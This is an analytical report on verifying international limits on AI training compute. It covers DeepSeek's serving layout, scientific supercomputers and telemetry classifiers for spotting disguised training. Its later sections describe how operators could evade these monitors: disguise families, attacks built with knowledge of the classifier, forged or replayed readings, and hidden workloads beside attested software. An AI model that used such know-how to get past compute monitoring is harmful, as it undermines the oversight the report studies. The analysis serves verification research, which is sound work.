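When writing answers, DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over more than twice as many chips as in training. But when reading prompts, it moved tokens between servers the same way as in training, and it did most of the arithmetic for both training and serving in the same 8-bit format. An inspector therefore could not use the cabling or the number format to tell training from serving.

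All 2,048 training chips worked in step, while the serving groups were independent of one another. By DeepSeek's figures, a server read about 73,700 tokens per second or wrote about 14,800, so the day's traffic would have occupied 95 servers with reading and 131 with writing, or about 24 groups of four and seven groups of 18. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that training sends about 100,000 times as much data between copies of a model as inference does.

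The 95 and 131 servers add up to 226, almost exactly the average that DeepSeek reported. Compute accounting relies on this sort of check, but the match is weak evidence here because DeepSeek supplied all the numbers and probably calculated the speed per server from the totals. A verifier would have to measure the speed independently, because if the servers could work faster than declared, the operator would have time left over for undeclared work.

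### How companies divide their computing

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, uses a small part of the company's computing. Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference that year, which would put final runs at about 7% of its total spending on computing.

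Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's total and 12.3% of Z.ai's. These estimates are very uncertain. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs, and excluding that model's family would lower MiniMax's share to about 12%. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computation than of spending.

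The balance between research and serving varies by company and year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after research took more the year before. Epoch AI uses press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and infers that it spent $2.7 billion on inference. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

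These are averages for whole companies, so one can infer little from them about any particular building. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* published three measures, one of which was the allocation of computing. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, where they would have access to records that no outside observer has.

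### Experiments

Most of the research budget goes to work that is hard to classify as either training or inference. Denain and Wu list running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, testing ideas before a final run, and training models that the company never releases. Many of these jobs are technically training because they update a model's weights, but the result may be a small model that researchers measure once and delete. Generating synthetic data is inference, although its purpose is to train another model. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 combines training and inference, because the model has to write many answers before it can learn from them.

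Some experiments use enough compute to fall under a strict rule. Before committing to 8-bit arithmetic for V3, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models with about 16 billion and 230 billion weights, training each on roughly a trillion tokens. If the larger model used 21 billion weights per token, as the similar DeepSeek-V2 did, one training run took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the draft treaty, DeepSeek would have needed approval for this test, even though its purpose was to compare number formats. A rule that applied only to released models would not cover it.

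A developer could also describe parts of a forbidden project as separate experiments. To check that claim, a verifier would need to know whether one run started from another's weights, which is information about the files, not the chips.

### Why one day's inspection is not enough

Other companies also move machines between jobs. Runway's *Borrowing the Night* (2026) describes the practice at a company that generates video with AI. Demand for its service peaks at about 9 a.m. New York time and is lowest at about 8 p.m., when it is sometimes less than half the peak. A program predicts demand for each part of the day and moves servers between a production cluster and a research cluster. Emptying a server, shutting it down in one cluster and setting it up in the other takes 20 to 60 minutes. Lim (2026) reports a similar system at LG AI Research, where an average of 52 chips had been idle for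 about 12 hours a day.

Runway evicts research jobs from borrowed servers when customers need them again, so it runs its protected jobs on a separate set of servers kept permanently for research. Borrowed servers work well for small experiments but would be poorly suited to a long training run that needs thousands of chips at once. However, an operator who cared more about a secret run than about its customers could keep using the servers for training even when customers needed them.

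An inventory of DeepSeek's serving pool would list the same 278 servers at noon and at midnight, even though some were released for other work at night. A floor plan could mislead, since the company designed its training network for up to 16,384 chips but connected just over two thousand. Power use would not settle how the servers were being used either. At the 10.2 kilowatts per server that Sastry and colleagues give for H100s, the pool would draw about 2.8 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts that satellites can practically detect. Because the released servers kept working, the site's consumption probably fell less at night than its traffic did, and a long training run would also be expected to draw steady power through the night.

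An inspector who visited once would learn only what the machines were doing during the visit. With a day's notice, an operator like Runway could switch every server back to serving customers before the inspector arrived. Records over time would be more useful. Runway keeps its schedules as files with a history of changes, so an inspector could see how many servers it had assigned to each job at each hour. But the operator writes those files, so the inspector would still need a measurement to check them against.

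### Hardware built for inference

Specialised chips could make training and serving easier to tell apart if companies served their models on hardware that was bad at training. NVIDIA's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, is a partial example. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calls it "a decode part", a chip for writing answers. The H20's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed is only an eighth of the H100's. In an analysis of 16 H20s writing answers for 64 requests at once, memory speed was the limit, so the H20's slower arithmetic mattered little, although it mattered a good deal for reading prompts.

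Operators still use the H20 both to read prompts and to write answers. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a separate arrangement of H20s for each stage, with groups of 16 or 32 chips for writing answers. Training on H20s would be slow and expensive, but a developer with several times as many chips could do it. The backward pass consists of the same kind of matrix multiplication as the forward pass, so a chip that can run a model can usually also compute gradients for it.

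Low-precision arithmetic does not reliably prevent training either. Developers long used 8-bit formats mainly to make inference cheaper, and according to Zhao and colleagues, no large open-source model before V3 had been trained with them. DeepSeek made 8-bit training work by keeping the most sensitive steps, along with the stored weights and gradients, at higher precision. A chip without any higher-precision arithmetic would be harder to adapt, but a regime that relied on this could fail if training methods improved further.

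Even a chip that runs only inference could contribute to training. Reinforcement learning needs large numbers of sample answers, and Zhao and colleagues describe the speed of generating them as a critical bottleneck. A developer could generate the samples on inference chips and update the model's weights on a smaller cluster elsewhere.

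## Scientific supercomputers built from AI chips

DeepSeek's servers switched between two kinds of AI work, but the same kind of chip can also run non-AI work for months. National laboratories buy data-centre GPUs to simulate the climate, turbulent air, molecules and nuclear weapons, so a rule based on the number of chips also covers their supercomputers.

### JUPITER and two American machines

JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, ranked fourth among the world's supercomputers in November 2025. *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025) reports that the machine's main partition has 5,884 nodes with four NVIDIA GH200 chips each, or 23,536 chips in total. A GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Each chip has its own 200-gigabit-per-second network link.

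The table compares JUPITER with two machines at US Department of Energy laboratories. Perlmutter at Berkeley supports open science, and El Capitan at Livermore runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons. The speeds are the makers' ratings for 16-bit arithmetic, and the times assume 40% utilisation.

| Machine | AI chips | FLOP per second | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
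| Perlmutter | 7,168 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13 days | 3.5 years |
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 30 hours | 4 months |
| El Capitan | 44,544 | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 16 hours | 2 months |

JUPITER would have met two of the three tests in Executive Order 14110, since it stands on one site and its links are faster than 100 gigabits per second. It would have failed the third, a speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, because even NVIDIA's highest figure for its AI performance, 90 exaflops, is 10% short. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would cover all three machines, which exceed it many times over. The stricter of the two speed limits in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, would prohibit JUPITER and El Capitan.

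Scientists apply for time on Jülich's machines through peer review, and their projects cover physics, climate, biology, chemistry and AI. When Jülich was choosing a supplier for JUPITER, it prepared 16 test programs from this mix, including three for AI. In the reference runs on an older machine, a job's size revealed little about its purpose. The language-model training test used 96 nodes, while the climate model ICON used 120 in one test and 300 in another. A fluid-dynamics program ran on 642 nodes with 2,568 GPUs, which is more GPUs than DeepSeek used to train V3.

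### How a simulation uses the chips

A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and gives each chip a patch of them. The chip calculates the next values of wind, temperature and pressure in its patch, sends the values along the edges to the chips with the adjoining patches, and waits for theirs. Then all the chips move on to the next time step. Training also alternates between calculation and exchange, and in both cases one slow chip can hold up thousands of others.

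Simulations and training exchange data between chips in different patterns. In a weather simulation, a chip that calculates a patch of 100 by 100 columns of air handles 10,000 columns but sends only the 400 or so along the edges to a few neighbouring chips. In training, gradient synchronisation involves every copy of the model. Heavy traffic that combines data from all the chips is therefore a sign of training, but not a reliable one, because some weather and materials programs use Fourier transforms, which may require every chip to exchange data with every other. Training also produces some traffic between neighbours, when groups of chips that hold successive layers pass data to each other.

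Total power is even less informative. JUPITER was ranked on its speed at solving a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Its speed and efficiency in that test imply that it drew about 15.8 megawatts. The chips are rated for a maximum of 680 watts each, or 16 megawatts for the whole partition, so a training run could hardly have drawn much more.

Everyday science jobs are usually smaller and less steady. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni et al., 2025) analysed 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter in March 2025. Of these, 85% ran on a single node of four GPUs, and jobs on several nodes typically took one to three hours. Among jobs that used only the 64-bit units, the least steady GPU in the median job averaged 40% of its own peak activity, compared with 60% among jobs that used only the matrix units, which do most of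 the computation in AI.

Perlmutter's queue also stops every job after 48 hours. This limit makes a months-long training run inconvenient but doesn't prevent it, because users could repeatedly save the model's weights and rejoin the queue, as they do for long simulations. One 48-hour job on all of Perlmutter's GPUs could perform about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 15 times the level at which the draft treaty requires approval.

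### High-precision science on low-precision units

Arithmetic precision looks like a better clue, but activity on a GPU's matrix units does not establish that a job is AI. Scientific simulations typically require 64-bit numbers (AIwire, 2025), whereas AI developers train models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. On Perlmutter, 44% of jobs used only the 64-bit units, 6% used only the matrix units, and 18% used both. GPUs of Perlmutter's type can also multiply 64-bit numbers on their matrix units, so a scientific simulation could use those units too.

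Newer methods make the difference even less clear. The Ozaki scheme cuts each 64-bit number into slices short enough for low-precision units. The chip multiplies the slices separately and adds the products at high precision. Eight slices of seven binary digits are enough to hold the 53 significant digits of a 64-bit number, so multiplying two matrices takes 8 × 8 = 64 low-precision matrix multiplications. Leaving out the products too small to matter reduces this to 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36.

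The method saves time only if the low-precision units are more than 36 times as fast as the 64-bit units. JUPITER's rated 8-bit speed is about 40 times its measured 64-bit speed, so it would gain very little. NVIDIA's B200, the successor to the H100, suits the method better because it is faster at 8-bit arithmetic and slower at native 64-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA has added this kind of emulation to its standard mathematics library. A program that relied on it would keep the low-precision units busy and leave the 64-bit units almost idle, so a monitoring system that checked only precision would misclassify it as AI.

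This will affect some sciences much more than others. The scheme speeds up the multiplication of large matrices, which is common in quantum chemistry but a small part of most climate models. Cankur and colleagues classified 81% of Perlmutter's jobs as limited by memory speed, and faster arithmetic would do little to speed those up. For now, heavy 64-bit activity is reasonable evidence that a job is scientific, provided its operator isn't disguising it, but the absence of such activity is weaker evidence each year that a job is not scientific.

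### Sorting jobs when nobody is hiding anything

Shared scientific supercomputers should be an easy place to test whether a monitor can tell AI from other work, because their users have no reason to disguise what they run. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites two studies as evidence that this is feasible, but neither study tested it.

In the older study, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues collected 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster at MIT, each training one of 26 types of neural network. They gave classifiers about a minute of readings from each GPU, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. The best classifier identified the type correctly 93.02% of the time using samples from the middle of the job. Samples from the first minute gave worse results, possibly because all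 the jobs begin by loading data. The collection included no other scientific programs, though Tang and colleagues planned to add some later. If ordinary readings can distinguish one neural network from another, they can probably distinguish a neural network from a climate model, but that is an inference.

The second study, *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* (Weakley, Michael and colleagues, 2023), did cover both kinds of work, on two machines at Indiana University. Rahman and Tajdari list it under a different title and date it to 2025. A panel of experts sorted 645 applications into AI and non-AI, using the programs' names and the descriptions researchers had submitted with their projects. AI applications ran for 1,162,885 hours and the others for 694,475, so AI took up 63% of the time. The study has no accuracy figure because it didn't use a classifier. Sorting jobs by names and descriptions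 is sensible when users are honest, but useless against a prover who falsifies them.

Weakley and colleagues also found that 53% of the jobs that had reserved GPUs never used them. A verifier who added up reserved hours would badly overestimate the work done at such a site, and a dishonest operator could claim that chips used for training had been idle.

Another comparison, *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter*, found that machine-learning jobs at a national computing centre drew enough power to push GPU nodes to their temperature limits. This finding compares groups of jobs and doesn't give an error rate for identifying a single job. Rahman and Tajdari included 65 runs of scientific code in their experiments, which were mainly about disguised training, but each of those runs used one server with at most eight GPUs. None of these studies measures how often a monitor would confuse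 a simulation on thousands of chips with a training run of the same size.

### Five ways to check a simulation

Baker and colleagues deal with non-AI work in an appendix of about 130 words. They list five options:

1. The prover runs the job on chips that are not specialised for AI.
2. The prover does the task with neural networks instead, so that methods for checking AI work apply.
3. The two sides use a checking protocol designed for that type of job.
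4. The verifier classifies the job as non-AI from its code, its patterns of data movement or perhaps the design of the cluster.
5. If the job is not sensitive, the verifier uses methods that do not protect confidentiality.

For an open-source climate model such as ICON, the last option is the simplest. Inspectors could read the code, watch the job run and examine the output. They would still have to confirm that the chips were running that code and nothing else.

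A tailored protocol based on proof-of-learning could supply some of that assurance. In proof-of-learning, a developer saves a model's weights at intervals, and the verifier repeats a few stretches of training to check whether they lead from one saved version to the next. Climate models also save their state at intervals, so an inspector could start from one file, simulate the following week and compare the result with the next file. Because the equations amplify tiny differences, the inspector would have to reproduce the original rounding or keep the stretches short.

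ICON would be easy to classify from its code, but the cluster's design would not help, because JUPITER uses the same nodes and network for simulations and for training.

The first two options would make climate scientists' work much harder. JUPITER has a planned partition of ordinary processors, but its speed would be a little over 5 petaflops, about a 200th of the main partition's, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. Work that takes the main partition a day could take more than six months, although the gap would be smaller for programs that depend on memory speed. Neural networks already make good weather forecasts, but they learn from past weather and conventional simulations, and a climate model also has to describe conditions that nobody has observed. Replacing a climate model with a neural network would also mean training one, which the verifier wants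 to limit.

Most of the list would not work for a classified simulation of a nuclear weapon, because the state would not let foreign inspectors read the code or watch the job. It could agree to a tailored protocol only if a sealed computer trusted by both sides repeated the work and revealed nothing except whether the results matched. Nobody has designed such a protocol for weapons codes. A neural network trained on weapons data would be just as secret as the simulation, and its designers could not easily check it because most nuclear states no longer carry out explosive tests.

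The remaining options are classifying workloads by their data movement and using ordinary processors. Inspectors could look for exchanges between neighbouring chips without seeing what the data meant, but traffic patterns might themselves reveal something about the weapon, and the operator could run a small amount of simulation to hide a large amount of training. Ordinary processors would solve the problem without any disclosure, but the state would have to replace a machine like El Capitan with a much slower or much larger one.

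Baker and colleagues offer no worked example, test or error rate for any of the options. They also do not say how to handle a job that is partly AI, such as a climate model in which a neural network represents the clouds. Designing a protocol for each of the 645 applications at Indiana would be impractical. The great majority of science jobs are too small to need individual checks under their framework, though the verifier would still have to add them up.

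### Whether to exempt science machines

The case for an exemption is that an AI agreement is not meant to limit these simulations. Checking them would take researchers' time and might expose unpublished work. Public centres are already fairly open. Outside reviewers judge project proposals, and a project that used thousands of chips for months without publishing anything would attract questions. Nuclear states might refuse any agreement that sent inspectors into their weapons laboratories.

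"Science machine" is not a stable category, because the same supercomputer can also be used to train AI models. insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025) describes JUPITER as suitable for training the largest AI models. Fraunhofer IAIS's *JUPITER selects first AI projects* (2025) reports that ten AI teams won access in a national competition. JUPITER is also the training system for one of the European Union's 19 "AI factories", according to ISC's *The JUPITER AI Factory* (2026), and the OECD lists private companies among the factory's users. Exempting the whole machine would also exempt this AI work.

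A machine that spent nearly all its time on science could still train a large model. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, JUPITER could repeat V3's pretraining in less than five days, or about 1.3% of a year. A state that wanted to hide a training run would have a strong reason to use an exempt machine.

Exempting individual jobs would be safer than exempting whole machines. A large simulation with public code and a named research team could get a light check, while the machine's total computation would still be counted. Classified work could not be checked this way, so negotiators would have to limit the size of machines closed to inspectors. At 40% utilisation, about 80 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Reaching a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 8,000, which is still less than a fifth of the number of chips in El Capitan.

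## Telling training from other work by a chip's own readings

An inspector who isn't allowed to read an operator's code could still check how hard the chips are working. NVIDIA's GPUs report their power draw, temperature and memory use, and engineers use these readings, called telemetry, to catch faults. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether telemetry can also reveal training, including training that someone has tried to disguise. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers, the pair ran the test because a developer might try to pass off restricted training as simulation, rendering or inference, which the treaty permits.

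### Nine readings, once a second

The monitor records nine values every second:

- how busy the processor is
- how busy the memory is
- how much memory is occupied
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory (two values)
- the data sent to and received from the host computer (two values)

None of these readings contains any code, data or model weights. NVIDIA's standard management software provides them on every GPU the company has released since about 2016, and collecting them does not measurably slow the chip.

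Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 recordings, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200. Of the recordings, 867 were of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of non-AI work such as simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the software disguised its activity. The runs averaged under three minutes, whereas a large training run lasts weeks.

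A single snapshot of a chip's activity would not be enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari calculated the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic for 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. Processing prompts with the small language model GPT-2 gave almost exactly the same ratio as training. Rahman and Tajdari therefore look at how the readings change over time.

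Their program cuts each recording into overlapping windows, usually of 30 seconds, and summarises each window in 166 numbers. These include the average of each reading, how much it varies, how fast memory fills up, and whether power use repeats itself after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the chip is training.

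For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision into two stages. The first separates AI from other work, using all the readings. The second separates training from inference and leaves out absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. Leaving these out prevents the classifier from memorising how much power a particular chip uses, and an operator can't defeat it just by matching the power level of a chip that serves users.

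### Accuracy on familiar work

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly as training or not training. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Rahman and Tajdari kept each run's windows together when they split the data for testing, but the classifier could have learned from other runs of the same program. The 98.2% therefore applies to familiar kinds of work. An early version, trained only on undisguised programs, averaged 97.6% on undisguised programs that were new to it.

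The classifier worked nearly as well on unfamiliar hardware if its training data was varied. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% every time. Training on only one model worked less well. Classifiers trained on one data-centre chip were still more than 90% accurate on another, but those trained on a laptop or gaming chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A verifier would need labelled recordings from a range of data-centre hardware, though not necessarily from every model it monitored.

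### What a 3% false-positive rate means in practice

More than half of the recordings in the experiment were of training. Training might be rare in a data centre that mostly serves users, and a small false-positive rate would then produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose that 1% of the windows a verifier observes are training. Out of 10,000 windows, 100 are training and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, which is 303. The share of flagged windows that are really training is

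0.01 × 0.989 ÷ (0.01 × 0.989 + 0.99 × 0.0306) ≈ 0.25.

About three-quarters of the alarms are false. With one window every 30 seconds, 10,000 chips would produce roughly 870,000 false alarms a day. At a site that did no training, every alarm would be false.

The verifier could require a higher probability before raising an alarm, as Rahman and Tajdari suggest for cloud companies that don't want to bother legitimate customers. For nine out of ten alarms to be real in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11% without the classifier missing any more training. In practice, a stricter threshold would make it miss more, probably starting with disguised training.

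A monitor could also wait for several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the classifier would flag all three of three consecutive windows of non-training work only about 3 times in 100,000. It would still flag all three windows 97% of the time when the chip was training, and more than 99% of the triple alarms would come from actual training.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a program that looks like training in one window will probably look like training in the next. If the 3% consists mainly of a few programs that the classifier always gets wrong, three alarms are hardly more informative than one. Rahman and Tajdari's results with different window lengths suggest that the errors do persist. Accuracy was 98.15% with 5 seconds of readings and stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for all lengths from 15 seconds to two minutes. If most errors came from random noise,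 increasing the readings from 5 seconds to two minutes should have removed nearly all of them.

Averaging over a month would therefore not correct a classifier that consistently mistook a company's chatbot service for training. An inspector could investigate the service once, confirm that it was inference, and tell the system to ignore that pattern, but the operator would then know of a pattern that no longer set off alarms. Consistent errors also help the operator when the classifier misses training, because a disguise that works for 30 seconds may work for the whole run.

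### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises, measured how well the existing classifier detected them, and retrained it on the new examples. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had trained on a family, it detected every new run of that family.

An inspector can't count on having examples of the disguise an operator uses. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also trained the classifier with one family of disguises left out and tested it on that family. The table gives the range of detection rates for each broad class, first for a classifier trained only on undisguised work and then for one also trained on other disguises.

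| Class of disguise | Trained on undisguised work only | Trained on other disguises too |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Passing training off as inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combinations of methods on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Disguises across several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

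Average detection was 95.2% across the 18 families that did not use inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% across all 20. These averages overstate how well the classifier would do against an operator, who would choose the disguise that worked best. The classifier caught five of the 20 families less than 90% of the time. One of those five, which changed how busy the chip appeared and used no inside knowledge, evaded it in 41% of cases.

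An average detection rate doesn't show whether the missed windows are spread evenly across disguised runs or concentrated in some of them. If the classifier flags 59% of the windows in every disguised run, each run will stand out clearly from honest work, where only about 3% of windows cause alarms. If it flags all of the windows in some runs and none in others, an operator who finds a disguise that works can keep using it.

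The results for several chips are the most encouraging, since no one trains a large model on a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari tried four families of disguise on servers with up to eight chips, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of each family, even when it had not trained on that family. They think this is because traffic between chips is hard to disguise, and say the classifier learned to recognise the exchanges of weights and gradients over NVIDIA's fast links. But none of the nine readings measures traffic on those links, so the classifier could have detected the exchanges only through side effects, such as brief changes in power or processor activity.

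The four families also come from the fourth round, when the attacker did not yet have access to the classifier's internals. Training on many chips is plausibly harder to hide, but four families are weak evidence for that.

### When both sides know the detector

In the fifth round, the attacker could study the current classifier and design disguises against it. That classifier's detection rate ranged from 6% to 100%. The 43–87% in the table is for a later version, which Rahman and Tajdari had retrained on similar disguises but not on the one being tested. The 43% was for a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. The average for fine-tuning the whole model was 87%.

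Rahman and Tajdari call this level of access "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. That may be right for a national regulator that keeps its methods confidential, but under a treaty between rivals, such access would probably be normal. A state is unlikely to accept accusations based on a secret program written by its adversary, or to let that program run on its chips without checking that it does not steal anything. Both parties would want to inspect the detector, so each could also practice evading it.

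Results under a treaty may be worse than 43–87%. If the verifier retrained the classifier, it would have to show the new version to the other side, which could then look for weaknesses again. The relevant range would then be 6–100%, the results for a classifier that the operator has already studied. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they have not run enough rounds to learn whether resistance to informed attackers improves in general.

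A verifier that stored chip readings could run each new version of its classifier on them. An operator can test a disguise only against the current classifier, so it would have to worry that a later version would expose runs it had already finished. In these experiments, retraining the classifier on a disguise exposed that disguise completely. But the verifier would first have to think of the disguise itself or get an example from a whistleblower.

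Rahman and Tajdari's main answer is that disguising training reduces throughput, the amount of training a chip does in a given time, because the chip spends part of its time idle or on decoy work. They conclude that the economics are "unviable at frontier scale", but they argue for this loss and did not measure it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a sensor outside the chip and measured losses of 28% to 69% for four disguises on a single GPU.

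If losses of that size also applied to large clusters, a disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Whether that would deter anyone depends on the limit. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s need about three days to reach the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the slowest of the four disguises would extend that to nine or ten days. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would turn ten months into more than two and a half years. A company in a commercial race could hardly accept such a delay, but a government that wanted one secret model might tolerate it or use more chips.

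### What the energy argument supports

Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason to expect the monitor to detect training even when an operator tries to hide it. Since training on a token takes three times as much computation as inference, they infer that it also takes three times as much energy. They argue that an operator can spread this energy use over time but cannot avoid it without giving up the weight updates.

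The monitor records power, not the number of tokens. Suppose a model uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token. In an hour at 40% utilisation, an H100 could train the model on about 3.4 million tokens or use it to read about 10 million tokens of users' prompts. Either job takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and could use about the same amount of energy, so an inspector with only the power reading could not tell which had happened.

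Energy per token doesn't follow the FLOP count closely either. By DeepSeek's figures, an eight-chip server trained V3 on about 12,300 tokens per second, and a similar server later generated about 14,800 tokens per second for users. To use a third as much energy per token, as the FLOP count would predict, the second server would have had to draw only about 40% as much power as the first. The two speeds are close because memory speed limits how fast a server can generate answers.

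Training and inference often differ in power use, and Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which inference used less. This average difference helps when nobody is trying to hide anything, but an operator could choose a kind of inference that draws as much power as training. The second stage of the classifier ignores absolute power levels and relies on the rhythm of the readings, which total energy does not necessarily determine.

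The energy argument does support an upper limit on how much training a chip has done. Each operation takes some minimum amount of energy on a given chip, so a chip that has drawn little power for a month can't have done much training. The argument could also support an accounting check. If the verifier had a trustworthy count of the tokens a site had served, and had measured how much energy serving them takes, the operator would have to explain any large surplus in energy use. The token count would have to come from somewhere other than the nine readings.

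### Work missing from the tests

Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines were single servers with eight chips. They expect training across many servers to be at least as recognisable, because the chips must communicate so much. That is plausible, but chips also communicate heavily in large inference services, such as DeepSeek's, which uses groups of 144 chips. Nobody has tested the classifier on such a service.

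The inference recordings include models of up to 671 billion weights, but Rahman and Tajdari say their catalogue lacks services with many simultaneous users. This is a serious omission, since such services would make up much of the permitted work in monitored data centres. Their load and mix of reading prompts and writing answers change constantly. The false-positive rate on this work could be well above or below 3%. The catalogue also lacks data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics.

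The paper covers training of image classifiers and language models of up to 70 billion weights, as well as several kinds of fine-tuning. It names no reinforcement-learning workload. Reinforcement learning includes so much inference that good results on conventional training may not carry over to it.

All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard framework for training neural networks. An operator who wrote low-level code for the chip could control its activity more precisely, but Rahman and Tajdari did not test this. They also tested only NVIDIA chips released since 2020, and no processors from Google, Amazon or the Chinese company Huawei.

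### Protecting the readings from forgery

All of these results depend on the readings being genuine. An operator with full control of a server could report made-up numbers or replay a recording of ordinary inference, and improving the classifier would not help.

The assumption is easiest to defend in a commercial cloud, where the customer controls its own programs but the cloud company controls the operating system and the hardware and can collect the readings itself. The cloud company could therefore use existing chips to look for unreported training by its customers, as long as it did not rent out whole servers on which customers installed their own operating systems. Such monitoring would matter for rules with a compute threshold, because a developer might split a run between several cloud companies, and investigators could piece the run together only if each company recognised its own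 part as training.

A treaty inspector faces a harder case, because the operator being monitored owns the machines. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the hardware would have to provide:

1. The monitoring program must get the values from a source that the operator can't alter.
2. The chip must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware. Each transmission must also include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that old readings can't be replayed.
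3. The machine must verify the monitoring software when it starts, so that the operator can't substitute a version that labels everything as inference.

The GPU's power readings could be compared with an outside measurement on only one machine, a desktop computer connected to a household smart plug. The two agreed well for undisguised work. But some disguises made the rest of the computer draw 180–230 watts instead of the usual 68–80, and the GPU's own readings did not show this.

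Part of the necessary technology already exists. NVIDIA describes its Fleet Intelligence service as a program on the host computer that sends telemetry to the cloud and cryptographically checks the integrity of the GPUs. NVIDIA originally announced it as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to manage power use and find faults. But the operator controls the host computer, so confirming that a GPU is genuine does not by itself protect the readings that pass through that computer.

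The cryptographic check is called attestation. As the chip starts up, it records a fingerprint of the software it loads. It then uses its secret key, as in a location check, to sign a report containing the fingerprint. A remote inspector compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines whether attestation would be good enough for a treaty. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are protected areas of a chip where software can run without interference from the machine's owner.

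Companies such as Apple and WhatsApp already use TEEs to convince customers that nobody can read their data, so there is commercial demand for stronger TEEs. But attestation shows only which software started in one protected area, and an operator could start a second one on the same machine to run something else. The monitoring software would therefore have to cover the whole chip, not just one declared job. Gloria Z calculates that even 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days.

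Rival states would have further reasons for distrust. The operator physically holds the chips and could try to extract their keys with laboratory equipment. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could produce convincing reports without having a chip. China would have to trust that an American company had not given those keys to the US government. Neither side can easily check that a finished chip matches its published design, and Gloria Z considers this lack of auditability the biggest problem. Open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan, are a start, but factories and supply chains remain largely closed to outsiders.

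### Testing a chip without trusting it

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that both the chip and its host computer may report false readings. They point out that even an H100 has no sealed log, and that an operator with full access can reset or forge its counters. They propose instead giving the chip a task and measuring how long it takes. Two programs on one chip compete for the same resources, so the task should take longer on a busy chip.

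Researchers have tried three kinds of puzzle. One requires many guesses in parallel, another requires a long chain of steps that must be done in order, and the third requires multiplying large matrices, which occupies the units that do most AI work. In each case the verifier checks the answer and compares the chip's average solving time with a limit. On an H100, matrix puzzles took longer when a language model was also running, and larger models caused longer delays. However, running puzzles constantly uses a lot of power and slows down the chip's legitimate work.

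Their fourth test checks the chip's memory and runs only occasionally:

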